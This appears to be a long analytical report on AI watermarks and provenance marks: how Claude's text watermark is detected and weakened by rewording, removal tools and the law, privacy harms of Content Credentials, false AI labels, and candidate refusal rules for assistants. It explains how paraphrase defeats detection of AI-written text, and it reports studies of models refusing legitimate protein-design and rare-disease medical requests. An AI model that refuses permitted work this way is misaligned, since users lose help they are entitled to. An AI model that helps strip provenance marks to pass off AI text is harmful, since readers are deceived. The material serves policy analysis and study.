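The test below is much simpler than Claude's own scheme, but it shows how detection works and why editing weakens it. Suppose that at each point in a text the key splits the available words in half, and the words in one half count as "marked". Someone writing without the key will use marked words about half the time, so 200 words will include 100 marked ones on average, with a standard deviation of 7.07 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½).

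A model that leans towards marked words might produce 130 of them, 30 more than expected. Dividing 30 by 7.07 gives a score of 4.24. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high by chance.

Now someone without the key rewords 120 of the 200 words, chosen at random. Of the 80 unchanged words, about 52 are still marked. About half of the 120 new words are marked by chance, which adds 60. The total is 112, and the score falls to 1.70. Roughly one in twenty human-written passages scores that high, so treating 1.70 as proof would lead to many false accusations.

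| Passage | Marked words, on average | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words by a person | 100 | 0 |
| 200 words by the marked model | 130 | 4.24 |
| The same, with 120 words reworded | 112 | 1.70 |
| 200 words by a person, 10 of them replaced by the model | 101.5 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 words by the marked model | 650 | 9.49 |
| The same, with 600 words reworded | 560 | 3.79 |

Rewording that hides the watermark in a short passage leaves a fairly strong signal in a long one, even when the same proportion of the text is reworded. Light proofreading by the model barely changes the detection score.

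Real schemes are more fragile than this one, because each choice also depends on the words before it. In *Watermarking*, Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calculate the effect of random substitutions by an editor without the key. In SynthID-Text, each choice generally depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one token spoils the test for that token and the next four. By their formula, a copy editor who changed one token in ten would leave about 59 per cent of the original bias.

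The EU code of practice requires signatories to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens. In a simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, text of about that length could be too short for a firm verdict after ordinary editing. They suggest detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases, which seems wise.

The watermark score doesn't depend on why someone changed the words. A copy editor might reword those 120 words to shorten the sentences, and a student might make identical changes to hide that Claude wrote the essay. Both start and end with the same text, so the score is the same. An assistant asked to do the rewording can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so it can't help the copy editor and refuse the student. It normally can't even tell whether the draft has a watermark, because the mark isn't visible like the one on a picture agency's preview, and the assistant doesn't have the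 key needed to detect it.

### The case against the mark

Guillaume Meyer, a Paris entrepreneur, built the most popular remover and said the first version took about five hours. It soon had more than 14,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Meyer told Business Insider, as quoted by The Next Web, that he supports attribution but objects to a technique that "treats authorship as a binary thing". The mark looks the same whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited someone else's.

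Sabrina Ramonov, who teaches people to use AI, released a free tool that removes marks left by Claude and ChatGPT. She wrote that watermarks "punish normal users, not bad actors". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* described one group of normal users, communications staff who write their own press releases and have Claude tidy, format or translate them.

Anthropic replied in a blog post that the mark doesn't indicate who owns or wrote a text and doesn't change users' rights. In *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude’s AI Text Watermark*, Gizmodo found little reassurance in this, since a blog post isn't binding and many readers will assume that Claude wrote the whole of any marked text.

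The critics have a stronger case for translation than for light editing. The press officer who has Claude fix a few commas probably has little to worry about. The one who has Claude translate the release will get a fully marked text, even though every idea and fact in it came from a person. So would a Portuguese novelist who used Claude to translate her own book into English. Ramonov is also right that someone determined to deceive can remove the mark more easily than an ordinary user who doesn't know it is there, but the tools that help the novelist work just as well for someone trying to deceive.

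Edwards, the internet-law scholar, has less sympathy for the critics. The AI Act exempts tools that merely assist with standard editing, but Edwards points out that it doesn't forbid marking such text. Marks would be of very little use if the law allowed them only on text that was entirely AI-generated. Edwards thinks mistaken assumptions about a mark are mostly a problem of social norms, and that writers whose reputations couldn't survive a Claude watermark shouldn't use Claude. Writers can follow that advice more easily now that Anthropic has explained the mark than if they had discovered it later.

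People also disagreed about why users in, say, Texas should get a mark that European law requires. Anthropic says it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region. Raschka, an independent AI researcher, found this puzzling, because watermarking happens while the model is writing and needs no retraining, so Anthropic could apply it only to European users. A reader replied that Anthropic can't know where a text will end up. Raschka asked in response whether the exporter, instead of the manufacturer, should be liable when a drug sold legally in the US is exported to Europe, where it isn't approved. The reader's point works better as an explanation of why a cautious company would mark text everywhere than as evidence that the law requires it. OpenAI's announcement about text in October concerned the European Union.

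### Whether anyone may remove it, and whether the mark can last

As with pictures, the AI Act doesn't stop a member of the public from removing a text mark or publishing a tool that does. Edwards and two other academics who spoke to Business Insider, Konrad Kollnig of Maastricht University and Dmitri Roussinov of the University of Strathclyde, broadly agree. Roussinov added that if a removal tool uses AI to regenerate the text, the tool's provider may have to mark the result.

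Kollnig and Edwards differ on whether Anthropic's terms prohibit making or sharing a remover. Kollnig said they don't appear to. Edwards found a clause in the consumer terms against "bypassing any of our systems or protective measures" that Anthropic could stretch to cover a remover, which could lead to a suspended account or a lawsuit. Kollnig's reading seems more natural. The clause appears alongside rules against malware and attacks that overload a website, and someone who rewords a paragraph in their own word processor isn't interfering with Anthropic's service. Edwards doubts that Anthropic would sue anyway, because of the bad publicity. A person who removes the mark to pass the text off as their own could still break Anthropic's usage policy.

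Edwards also considered section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, which makes it a crime to make or supply tools for hacking. It resembles the DMCA's tool bans but requires proof of intent, so she thinks a case against a watermark remover would be hard to win. More likely, consumer-protection authorities and copyright lawyers will treat the use of a remover as evidence of guilt. That is reasonable if someone ran a tool sold for the purpose and then denied using AI, but it would be unfair to infer guilt from a weak or missing mark, which ordinary editing often produces.

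Edwards thinks Anthropic complies with the Act even if anyone can remove the mark, because the Act allows for what is technically feasible. She expects the mark to stay useful in everyday life, since most people won't bother to use a removal tool.

Few experts expect the watermark to withstand someone who tries to remove it. Thibaud Gloaguen, a researcher at ETH Zurich, told Business Insider that "there will always be ways to remove the watermark", such as rewording the whole passage. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that no watermark can withstand every efficient attacker who can make small changes and judge whether the text is still good. The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that survive weaker attackers, and most real users are much weaker.

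Detectors are improving too. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) tested a new detector on text that software had paraphrased up to eight times, including passages as short as 300 tokens. The detector separated watermarked from unmarked text better than a standard count did. However, the study didn't use Claude's watermark, and a detector can beat the standard count after eight paraphrases and still make too many mistakes for a school to punish anyone on its evidence.

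There is less evidence that the removal tools work than their popularity suggests. The Next Web notes that Meyer's tool doesn't guarantee that the watermark is gone, and most of its users can't check because they have no detector.

### Who can check for the mark

In August, The Next Web expected Anthropic to release a public detector with its next model. When that model came out on 1 September, Anthropic opened the detector only as a private preview for eligible organisations, as MacRumors (2026) reported. The detector was still in preview in early December. Organisations can apply for access, and Anthropic plans to admit more over time. By early December, Anthropic listed 19 models that mark their text, from Opus 3 to the new Fable 5.2, although six of the older ones may not do so reliably under some developer settings.

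Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for the mark. Anthropic's list of eligible groups includes educational organisations but not individual students, so a university could check an essay whose author had no way to check it first, or to see whether an hour of grammar corrections had left a trace. This also weakens Edwards's point about social norms, since Anthropic decides who can draw conclusions from the mark and who can contest them.

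Caution about releasing a detector is reasonable because, as Kollnig warned, people can use a public detection tool to build better removers by trying a change and checking whether it worked. The code of practice allows companies to restrict a text detector whose results might mislead people, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can still use it. But the restriction is allowed only until reliable detection exists, and signatories' detectors must work with one another by 2 February 2027. Before then, Anthropic could let writers test their own drafts a few times a day, which would help an anxious student much more than a toolmaker who needs thousands of tries.

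### "Rewrite this in my voice"

The press wrote mostly about the removal tools and their makers, and almost nothing about how Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini answer when a user asks them to remove a watermark. What follows is therefore about how they should answer.

"Rewrite this in my voice" is an ordinary request for editing, and an assistant should help with it. Claude's rewrite will add a new watermark, even if the user wrote the draft, and will weaken any mark left from an earlier Claude draft. A warning on every edit would be tiresome, but the assistant should mention the mark if the user asks about it or has said that it matters, as a novelist with a strict publisher might.

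"Make this undetectable" is a harder request, partly because it's ambiguous. Most AI-detection services don't have Anthropic's key and look for stylistic habits such as favourite words and sentence patterns. They also make mistakes. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues that found much higher error rates for people writing in a second language. Someone who wrote every word of a job application may use this phrase because a detector has already flagged their writing as AI-generated.

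The assistant can ask who is going to check the text and why. A marketing writer who wants fewer stock phrases is asking for better prose. But if a student says that the course forbids AI and the essay is due tonight, the assistant should decline to disguise AI text, because that would help the student deceive the school, and offer to comment on whatever the student writes. It shouldn't promise either user that the text will pass a detector, because it can't run the detectors and a user who relies on a false promise could lose a job or a degree.

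When a user asks Claude to remove its own watermark, the request mainly calls for explaining the facts, even though it sounds like the clearest case for refusal. Claude chooses the words of any new version, so a rewrite of reasonable length will normally carry a new watermark, and a model that claimed to have removed it would probably be wrong. Claude can say this, explain what the watermark does and doesn't show, and offer to comment on the draft while the user does the writing. The words would then be the user's own, so the missing watermark wouldn't mislead anyone about who chose them.

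Unlike Claude, an assistant that doesn't watermark its output could remove Claude's watermark by rewriting the text. According to City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’*, Elon Musk's xAI was the only major developer of language models that didn't sign the EU code, although the Act still applies to it. An assistant without a watermark would have no more evidence than Claude about why a user wanted a paragraph reworded. It has a good reason to decline if the user openly asks it to remove the mark to pass the text off as human, but not if the user asks only for shorter sentences.

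### When a developer's model guards its own mark

Anthropic decides how Claude responds to requests about Anthropic's watermark, and its own interests conflict. It has told European regulators that its text will be detectable, so it would rather Claude didn't help people remove the watermark. But it also wants to keep the subscribers who dislike the watermark, which gives it a reason to let Claude be lenient. Neither interest has much to do with whether a particular reader will be deceived.

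If Claude declined to reword a paragraph and cited honesty, the real reason might be compliance. The user couldn't easily tell, and would have trouble proving it, because Anthropic controls both the model and the detector. Photographers who want assistants to protect their watermarks, by contrast, are asking companies they don't control.

Anthropic can avoid most of this conflict for ordinary editing. Claude's rewrites carry a new watermark, so Anthropic gains very little by training Claude to be suspicious of people who want their prose reworded. The EU code doesn't require such suspicion either, because its rule about users removing marks covers only metadata.

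The conflict is more serious when someone wants to test the watermark. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to help write software that measures how well SynthID-Text survives translation. Anthropic would be as poorly placed to judge the research as the recording industry was with Felten's paper. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's method, so comparing how Claude treats the two is a simple check for bias. If Claude would help the researcher test Gemini's watermark, it should help on the same terms with its own. If it thinks the software is too dangerous because it would also work as a removal tool, that objection applies to Google's watermark as well.

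Outsiders could test whether AI assistants protect their own developer's watermark more than a rival's, without access to any company's watermark key. They could send each major assistant the same requests, changing only the name of the company whose watermark is involved, and compare the answers. If an assistant refused more often when the watermark was its own developer's, concern for readers would not explain the difference, because unmarked text from a rival can mislead them just as badly.

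## When the mark itself does harm: exposed sources and mislabelled photographs

Most of the writers who objected to Claude's watermark worried about how readers would judge them, but marks can do other people more serious harm. The police or a hostile government can use a photograph's metadata to find the person in it, and a false AI label can discredit a picture of a real event.

### Photographs that gave people away

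In February 2006 the *Washington Post* published an interview with a 21-year-old hacker who controlled thousands of other people's computers. The reporter, Brian Krebs, had agreed not to reveal his name or home town, and the paper altered a picture that showed half his face. But the picture files still contained the location: Roland, Oklahoma, a town of 2,842 people. According to eWeek's *Washington Post Caught in Metadata Gaffe*, Slashdot users noticed the location and calculated that just over 1,300 of the residents were male. The paper then took the pictures down.

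*Vice* magazine made a similar mistake in December 2012, when its staff were travelling with John McAfee, a software tycoon whom police in Belize wanted to question about a neighbour's death. The magazine posted an iPhone photograph of him with the coordinates of a hotel swimming pool in Guatemala still in the file. Guatemalan police arrested him two days later, as the Columbia Journalism Review recounts.

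The police had good reason to look for both men, but the metadata that gave them away would have exposed a whistleblower just as easily. WITNESS, a group that helps people document human-rights abuses on video, cites McAfee alongside "recurring cases in human rights" in *Harms Modelling in the C2PA*.

Quinn Norton, a reporter for *Wired*, avoided the problem in 2006 when she photographed a founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay at home. She could crop out his face, but she knew the file also contained his location and a thumbnail of the uncropped picture, so she gave her editor a version without the original metadata. An AI assistant that refused to make such a version would not protect anyone.

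### What Content Credentials add

All three pictures carried ordinary camera metadata. There doesn't seem to be a public case of Content Credentials exposing a source, perhaps partly because few pictures have them. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), a survey by the news industry's technical standards body, found them in 15 of 6,845 sampled images in mid-2026.

The evidence about Content Credentials therefore comes mostly from studying the design and imagining what could go wrong. In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which includes seven scenarios and was reviewed by about thirty experts. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of the scenarios at length. In one, a documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software. By default, the software adds her account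 details to the credentials of everything she exports, and the setting that stops this is in a menu she has never opened. She sends a clip of a labour dispute to a press-freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the clip's credentials contain her name.

In another scenario, a human-rights organisation leaves its staff's names out of footage from a war zone. But the credentials still identify the software that signed the footage, which the organisation has used for years to sign videos under its own name. Few other people in the region use that software, so a government can work out who was filming.

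Checking a picture may also carry a risk. Depending on how the checker works, a reader's device may contact an outside server, which then has a log of who checked which picture and from where.

These scenarios are invented, so they can't show how often such harms will happen. But they are plausible, and WITNESS has no obvious reason to exaggerate. It takes part in C2PA, and its *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) calls this kind of infrastructure necessary but argues that it needs safeguards against surveillance.

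Colour laser printers are a precedent for a mark that can be used beyond its original purpose. Many print tiny yellow dots that record when and on which machine a page was printed. The stated purpose was to catch counterfeiters, but EFF points out that nothing in the technology limits it to that. Many people blamed the dots for the arrest of Reality Winner, who was accused of leaking a document that The Intercept published, but EFF noted that the affidavit behind the arrest relied on other evidence and did not mention the dots.

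### The standard's safeguards

C2PA has tried to reduce some of these dangers. In January 2024 it removed named people from its core standard, and a separate group now maintains an optional way to attach an identity, according to World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. C2PA also advises software makers to get a creator's consent before collecting data, but it can't force them to.

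The standard also allows redaction, which means removing an entry from an earlier record without discarding the rest. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Redaction* lists location and identity as typical things to remove. The software leaves a blank placeholder, so a checker can tell a deliberate removal from damage, and adds a signed note giving a reason, such as personal information. It can't redact the entries that record what someone did to the picture, which normally include the statement that AI generated or edited it. A photographer can therefore hide where a picture came from without hiding that AI was involved.

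Paquin (2026) explains in *Privacy for C2PA signers* why the signature is harder to make private. Each record carries a certificate, a kind of digital identity card for the device or software that signed it. The issuer can always recognise the certificate, even if it contains no name.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Optional identity | Creators don't have to attach a name | Software can attach one by default, and a government could require one |
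| Redaction | Removes a location or name but keeps the editing history | Readers can see that someone removed an entry and often what kind it was |
| A new certificate for every picture, as on Google's Pixel 10 phones | Strangers can't use the certificates to link two pictures to one phone | The issuer can still trace each certificate |
| Signatures that conceal the signer | Even the issuer can't trace the signer | Requires changes to the standard or to the software that checks credentials |

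Redacting a source's name from a file may also leave copies of the name elsewhere. C2PA warns in its own assessment of potential harms that earlier versions of a record may still be available online, where software can find them by matching the picture.

Removing the whole record instead also has a drawback. C2PA tells the public not to distrust a picture just because it has no credentials, since some creators have legitimate reasons to avoid them. World Privacy Forum found that systems built on the standard can still treat missing credentials as a bad sign. If credentials become common, the people in most danger may not be believed if they remove credentials from their pictures to protect themselves.

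### The DMCA's exception for personal data

Congress thought about privacy in 1998 too, but it was thinking of readers, not authors. In the text from the U.S. Copyright Office, section 1201(i) lets people break a lock that spies on them if four conditions hold:

1. The lock, or the work behind it, can collect or pass on personal information about the online activities of someone trying to open the work.
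2. It does this without a conspicuous notice and without giving that person a way to stop it.
3. Breaking the lock disables the collection and has no other effect on anyone's access to a work.
4. The person's only purpose is to prevent the collection, and they break no other law.

The filmmaker couldn't use this exception, because her software reveals who made a film, not who is watching it. She also wouldn't need it, because her credentials don't block access to anything. A reader whose device reports each picture they check is closer to what Congress had in mind. But the second condition is weak, because a company could apparently defeat the exception by giving prominent notice, even if the reader had no way to refuse the reporting.

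The third condition is a more useful model for an assistant. It lets people disable the part that invades their privacy and requires them to leave the rest alone, which is roughly what redaction does. Copying the fourth condition as well would be a mistake, because a person hiding from a violent former partner may also dislike Content Credentials in general, and that shouldn't count against them.

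### Real photographs labelled "Made with AI"

In May 2024 Meta began labelling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI", relying on signals such as the metadata that editing software adds. Photographers soon complained that real photographs were getting the label. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier, according to *Instagram’s ‘Made with AI’ label swapped out for ‘AI info’ after photographers’ complaints*. He suspected that Adobe's cropping tool had triggered it. The Verge's *Meta is incorrectly marking real photos as ‘Made by AI’* reported that he tried to turn the label off and couldn't.

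Meta said in Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* that even minor AI edits had triggered the label. In July it changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less likely to mislead, because it covers both AI-generated pictures and pictures edited with AI. But it is less informative, and Souza's photograph of a basketball game would still have carried it.

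The system also missed many fakes. According to SmartCompany, Tyler Stalman, who makes videos about technology, used Adobe's AI to remove a sign from a street photograph, and Meta labelled the photograph when he posted it. He then posted a version without the metadata, in which cartoonish monsters and a burning truck had been added to the same street, and Meta didn't label it. This was one person's test, but it illustrates the problem with relying on metadata, which is that anyone can avoid the label by removing the metadata, while honest users who leave it in place get labelled.

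Meta has since become more selective, at least in advertising, where it leaves the label off ads if its own AI tools have only resized a picture or corrected the colour. It seems to have improved less at catching fakes. In May 2026 the Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, expressed concern at reports that only some of the output from Meta's own AI tools was properly labelled.

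### Complaints about Adobe's software

Some artists say that Photoshop now mislabels their work. LiquidFractal (2026) complained on Adobe's forum in March, in *Will Content Credentials ever be optional?*, that Photoshop had marked a piece of digital art as the work of Firefly, an Adobe image generator that the artist refuses to use for ethical reasons. In June, ahweber (2026) reported in *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports* that the same mark appeared on every exported file, whether or not AI was used.

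These are complaints, and nobody on the forum established the cause. One experienced user couldn't reproduce ahweber's problem. Another asked LiquidFractal, who had used a ready-made template, whether the files inside it were free of AI. A third deleted everything from an image, added a blank white layer and still got the mark.

The most convincing explanation came from a volunteer expert, who said that Photoshop permanently marks a file once the user applies any generative tool to it, even if they later delete the result. Some ordinary-looking tools, including one for removing unwanted objects, can use Firefly unless the user switches that off. ahweber replied that Adobe's explanation mentioned only a "fully AI-generated image". Adobe's general FAQ describes Content Credentials as information about how someone created and edited a file, which fits the volunteer's account better but doesn't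 settle which tools trigger the mark.

If the volunteer is right, many of these marks accurately record how an image was edited but are misleading about the image as it is now. ahweber compared the mark to a claim that there is a ball in a box after somebody has taken it out. That complaint is fair when the label reads "AI-generated", but weaker when an entry records that someone used an AI tool on a certain date, since that did happen. Artists whose work is marked even though they have never used such a tool have the strongest complaint, because the recorded history is wrong too.

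### Should the issuer correct the mark?

One could reply that a false mark is the issuer's mistake, so the issuer should fix it and users shouldn't remove it. A good argument for this is that someone trying to deceive people will also say the label is wrong, and an assistant can't check how the image was edited. LiquidFractal may have been mistaken about the template. Removing the whole record also removes any accurate information in it.

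The people who complained had no effective way to get the mark corrected. Souza couldn't switch off Meta's label. Meta took about two months to change the wording for everyone, which is fairly quick for a company of its size, but a news photograph has lost most of its value by then. Five weeks after LiquidFractal's first post, other users were still trying to work out what triggered the mark. The forum offered ahweber a way to avoid AI tools in future and a petition for a master switch, which had 158 votes, but no way to correct a finished file. Neither company seems to publish how long an individual correction takes or how many it makes.

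C2PA's own rules don't help much here. They accept "invalid data" as a reason for redaction, so a photographer can correct a wrong date. But the entry about AI normally belongs to the group that nobody can redact. This restriction prevents people from deleting true entries, but it also leaves artists unable to remove false ones.

The issuer should still get the first chance to fix the problem, provided there is a working way to ask and the answer comes soon enough to help. Adobe could show users which tool triggered the mark before they export, which would resolve many disputes without anyone removing a mark. Until companies offer something like this, an artist who is told to wait for the issuer has to accept the label in practice.

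A false label can do much worse than damage an artist's reputation. WITNESS says that people now routinely dismiss real footage of atrocities as fake, and that this has become a dominant threat in the conflicts it documents. An AI label on genuine footage gives people an excuse to dismiss it.

### What an assistant could ask or offer

An assistant should remove a location, a device number or the user's own name from the user's picture without asking for a reason. Viewers don't need these details to tell whether the picture is real. Asking why could also do harm, because a source who explains the danger has put it in writing on a company's server. Uploading the picture puts it there too, so if a user mentions a confidential source before uploading anything, the assistant should suggest that they do the work on their own computer or ask a newsroom's security staff for help.

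It should also suggest keeping the original somewhere safe. Citizen Evidence Lab's *Sending encrypted photos while preserving metadata* (2020) explains that human-rights investigators use metadata to establish when and where someone took a picture, and lose a lot of time when it is missing. A source can publish the stripped copy and give the original to an investigator they trust.

If AI made the picture, the assistant can remove the location and keep the AI entry, although not every assistant has the software to sign the new record this requires. Sometimes the signature itself puts people in danger, as it did for the team in the war zone, and the whole record must be removed. The assistant can do this for a camera photograph, and for an AI-generated picture it can replace the record with a visible caption that says AI made it and identifies nobody.

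When a user says that an AI label is false, the assistant can ask what the picture started as and which tools the user has applied since. If the user has the original scan or an earlier version without the label, the assistant can help them redo the edit from there with the AI tools switched off, so there is no false label to remove. If an AI tool did remove a stranger from the background, the label is true and should stay, but the assistant can add a caption explaining how small the change was.

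Some honest users will have no earlier version of the image and will get no reply from the company that applied the label. For an illustration in a portfolio, the assistant can reasonably take the artist's word and remove the label, since a mistake would mislead few people about anything important. It should be more reluctant with a supposed news photograph of a disputed event, because a false denial could mislead many people. In that case, it could keep the label, add the photographer's account of how they took the picture, and help write a complaint to the company.

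## Possible refusal rules, tested on nine requests

An artist with a portfolio picture and a photographer with a disputed news picture can both ask an assistant to remove a false AI label, and a sensible person might answer them differently. A developer can't judge each case individually, so it has to train the model to follow a rule that will apply to millions of people it knows nothing about. Copyright law suggests several possible rules, but a refusal differs from a law in ways that affect which rule is best.

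### How a refusal differs from a law

An assistant has to decide whether to help before the user has acted, whereas a court usually judges something that has already been done. BuzzFeed had already published Gregory Mango's photograph under a false credit when he sued, so the judge could examine what had happened, hear the journalist's explanation and give reasons that BuzzFeed could challenge on appeal. If an assistant refuses, nobody finds out whether its guess about the user was right, so its mistakes are hard to notice.

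Judges can also act in advance, as one did in ordering a magazine to take down the DVD program DeCSS, but they have to explain their orders. Assistants often don't explain their refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies how models decline requests, includes 144 refusals from GPT-4o that gave no reason, 72 per cent of them identical. Newer models give reasons more often, but a filter can still block an answer without explanation. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) put specialist medical exam questions to Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. It refused 305 of them, and 266 of those replies contained only a code marking them as refusals.

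A refusal harms the user much less than a lawsuit would, though. A single violation of section 1202 can cost thousands of dollars, whereas a refused user loses a few minutes and can try another tool. Anthropic also tells users that running into an automatic block doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. Suspending an account is closer to a punishment, but a company can refuse a request without doing that. Because one wrong refusal usually does little damage, an assistant needs less evidence to refuse than a court needs to find someone liable, although an assistant can make the same mistake thousands of times a day.

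An assistant can also ask "Is this your picture?" and get an answer in seconds. Its developer can revise a bad rule within weeks, whereas blind readers waited nine years for the Librarian of Congress to drop the condition about other editions of an e-book. But a rule that relies on users' answers relies partly on people who have a reason to lie, and the assistant can't put them under oath or check what they say.

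### Four rules and the best case for each

Under a flat ban, the assistant refuses every request to remove a provenance mark. The main advantage is that nobody can persuade it to make an exception. A thief gains nothing by claiming to be the photographer, and the assistant never has to ask users for their private reasons. Outsiders could also check in an afternoon whether a developer was following the rule.

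Under a stated-purpose rule, the assistant helps unless the user states a harmful aim, such as selling somebody else's photograph. This treats the assistant much like photo-editing software, which works the same whatever the picture is for. The best argument for the rule is that wrongdoers have many other tools. If a thief can remove the watermark with a phone app, refusing people on suspicion mostly burdens honest users, and a court can deal with the thief later, with much better evidence.

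Under a context rule, the assistant considers everything it can see, including the picture, the conversation and the wording of the request. It refuses if this evidence gives it good reason to think that removing the mark would help someone infringe copyright or deceive people. The rule is roughly section 1202's intent test, extended to cover deception. In a doubtful case, the assistant can ask a question before deciding.

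A mark-and-owner rule starts from the mark instead of the user. The developer publishes a list of what the assistant will do:

- It removes location and other personal data for anyone who asks.
- It removes an ownership mark only for the owner.
- It keeps or replaces a mark that discloses AI, whoever owns the picture.
- It edits prose freely but doesn't set out to defeat a text watermark.
- It gives researchers more help once they have passed an identity check.

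The list's advantage is predictability. Users can read it beforehand, and two people who make the same request should get the same answer. It also protects viewers of a fake, who have no ownership rights to assert.

### The answers each rule gives

Suppose each user supplies only the details in the left-hand column, and the assistant follows its rule exactly.

| Request | Flat ban | Stated purpose | Context | Mark and owner |
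|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photographer has lost an original and wants their name off the only copy | Refuse | Help | Help, perhaps after a question | Help, if it accepts the claim of ownership |
| Clean up a picture agency's preview | Refuse | Help | Refuse and suggest a licence | Refuse |
| Delete the location from a witness's photograph | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |
| Make an essay "undetectable" | Refuse | Help | Ask who will check it | Edit the prose, but don't aim at the watermark |
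| Test how well an open-source watermark survives editing | Refuse | Help | Help | Require an identity check |
| Remove a stamp that stops a screen reader from reading a handout | Refuse | Help | Help | Refuse, because the student doesn't own the handout |
| Remove a false AI credential from a real photograph | Refuse | Help | Ask how the user made the picture | Keep the credential |
| Write an image resizer that drops metadata | Refuse | Help | Help | Unclear, because the assistant won't see the files |
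| Take the AI label off a fabricated clip of a politician | Refuse | Help | Refuse | Refuse |

The flat ban refuses all nine requests, and the stated-purpose rule allows all nine. The ban gives the right answer for the agency preview and the political clip, and perhaps for the essay, but the wrong one for most of the others. Refusing to write an image resizer would look so silly that a developer would soon make an exception. The stated-purpose rule allows the requests that the ban wrongly refuses, but it also allows the preview and the clip, because neither user has stated a bad purpose.

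**The lost original.** The photographer can't prove ownership with the unmarked file, because they have lost it. They may have other frames from the same shoot, and the name on the picture may match the name they gave the assistant. A liar could fake either, but the usual result of believing a liar is one unlicensed copy of one picture, which seems a tolerable risk. The answer changes if the mark belongs to an agency that sells the photographer's work, because the agency has a clean file and can send it.

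**The witness.** A reporter may make this request on the witness's behalf without owning the photograph. Under an ownership test, the assistant would refuse to remove the metadata and leave the witness in danger, so the list is right to treat personal data separately.

**The essay.** The mark-and-owner answer's apparent compromise makes little practical difference, because the same edits can improve an essay or hide where it came from. The context rule handles this better, because the user's reply about who will check the essay is at least relevant to whether anyone will be deceived.

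**The robustness test.** Anyone can download an open-source watermark, add it to their own pictures, edit them and count how many marks the detector still finds, all on their own computer. Requiring an identity check for this would bring back much of the trouble with the DMCA's research exception, which made researchers seek permission first.

The mark-and-owner rule fails badly on **the stamp**. The college owns the handout, so the assistant would refuse a student who needs to read it and doesn't intend to copy it. The list needs an exception for accessible copies. The college loses nothing, because the assistant can still put its name at the top of the readable text.

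**The false credential.** The rule protects AI labels because they give viewers accurate information, so it gives the wrong result when a label is false. A developer could add an exception for corrections, but the assistant would then have to judge whether the user's account was plausible, as it does under the context rule.

**The resizer.** The assistant can't ask who owns files it will never see, but it can choose sensible defaults, such as keeping photographers' names and licence terms and dropping the location. A signed Content Credential is harder to keep, because a record copied from the old file won't match the resized picture. The script would need software that can sign a new record. If the programmer doesn't have it, the assistant should still write the resizer and mention that the credentials will be lost.

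**The political clip.** Asking the user why they want this would achieve little, because they could falsely claim to be making satire, and many voters might see the clip before anyone corrected it. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibits synthetic media that falsely appears to come from a real candidate and doesn't disclose that it's synthetic. A genuine satirist loses very little if the assistant replaces an ugly logo with a clear caption saying the clip is invented.

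An assistant should therefore decide how far to trust an answer it can't check by considering what would happen if the answer were false. It can believe the photographer who lost the original on fairly weak evidence, but it shouldn't believe the maker of the clip on evidence that weak. With exceptions for accessible copies and false labels, the mark-and-owner list leads to nearly the same decisions as the context rule, though users can still read most of the list in advance.

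### How often models refuse honest people

Real models don't follow their rules exactly. Nobody has published a test like the table above for watermark requests, but researchers have measured mistaken refusals in biology, medicine and cybersecurity, where honest and dangerous requests also look alike.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three protein-design requests, putting each request to each model five times. The task was the same within each set, but the protein came from a harmless human source, a dangerous germ, or something under still tighter controls, such as a listed toxin. On average, the models refused 20.0 per cent of the harmless requests, but the rate varied enormously.

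| Model | Harmless requests refused | Most sensitive requests refused | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100.0% | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |

The gap between a model's refusal rates on sensitive and harmless requests shows how well it tells them apart. Kimi refused nearly everything, so its high score on the sensitive requests means little. The two Claude models show that a quick revision can also make things worse. Opus 4.5 already refused all the most sensitive requests, so the extra caution in Opus 4.7 could only add refusals of other requests, and refusals of harmless ones more than doubled.

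Even the most sensitive requests described legitimate research, so refusing them all wasn't necessarily right. To check this separately, Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 plainly harmful requests, and all five models in the table refused every one. The figures also reflect any filters a company runs around its model. Nearly all of the Claude refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, which suggests a filter with a few stock replies more than a model assessing each request.

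A more recent example is Claude Fable 5, which refused between 8.0 and 99.4 per cent of the questions in six of the eight medical question sets that Okonkwo and colleagues tested. It refused most often on rare diseases, where it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, while GPT-5 and two earlier Claude models refused none. It refused or wrongly answered 258 questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and the other three models all got 215 of those right. When the researchers tried a plainer wording on the refused rare-disease cases, it still refused 90.7 per cent of them. One set contained three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder, and Fable 5 answered two of them and refused the third.

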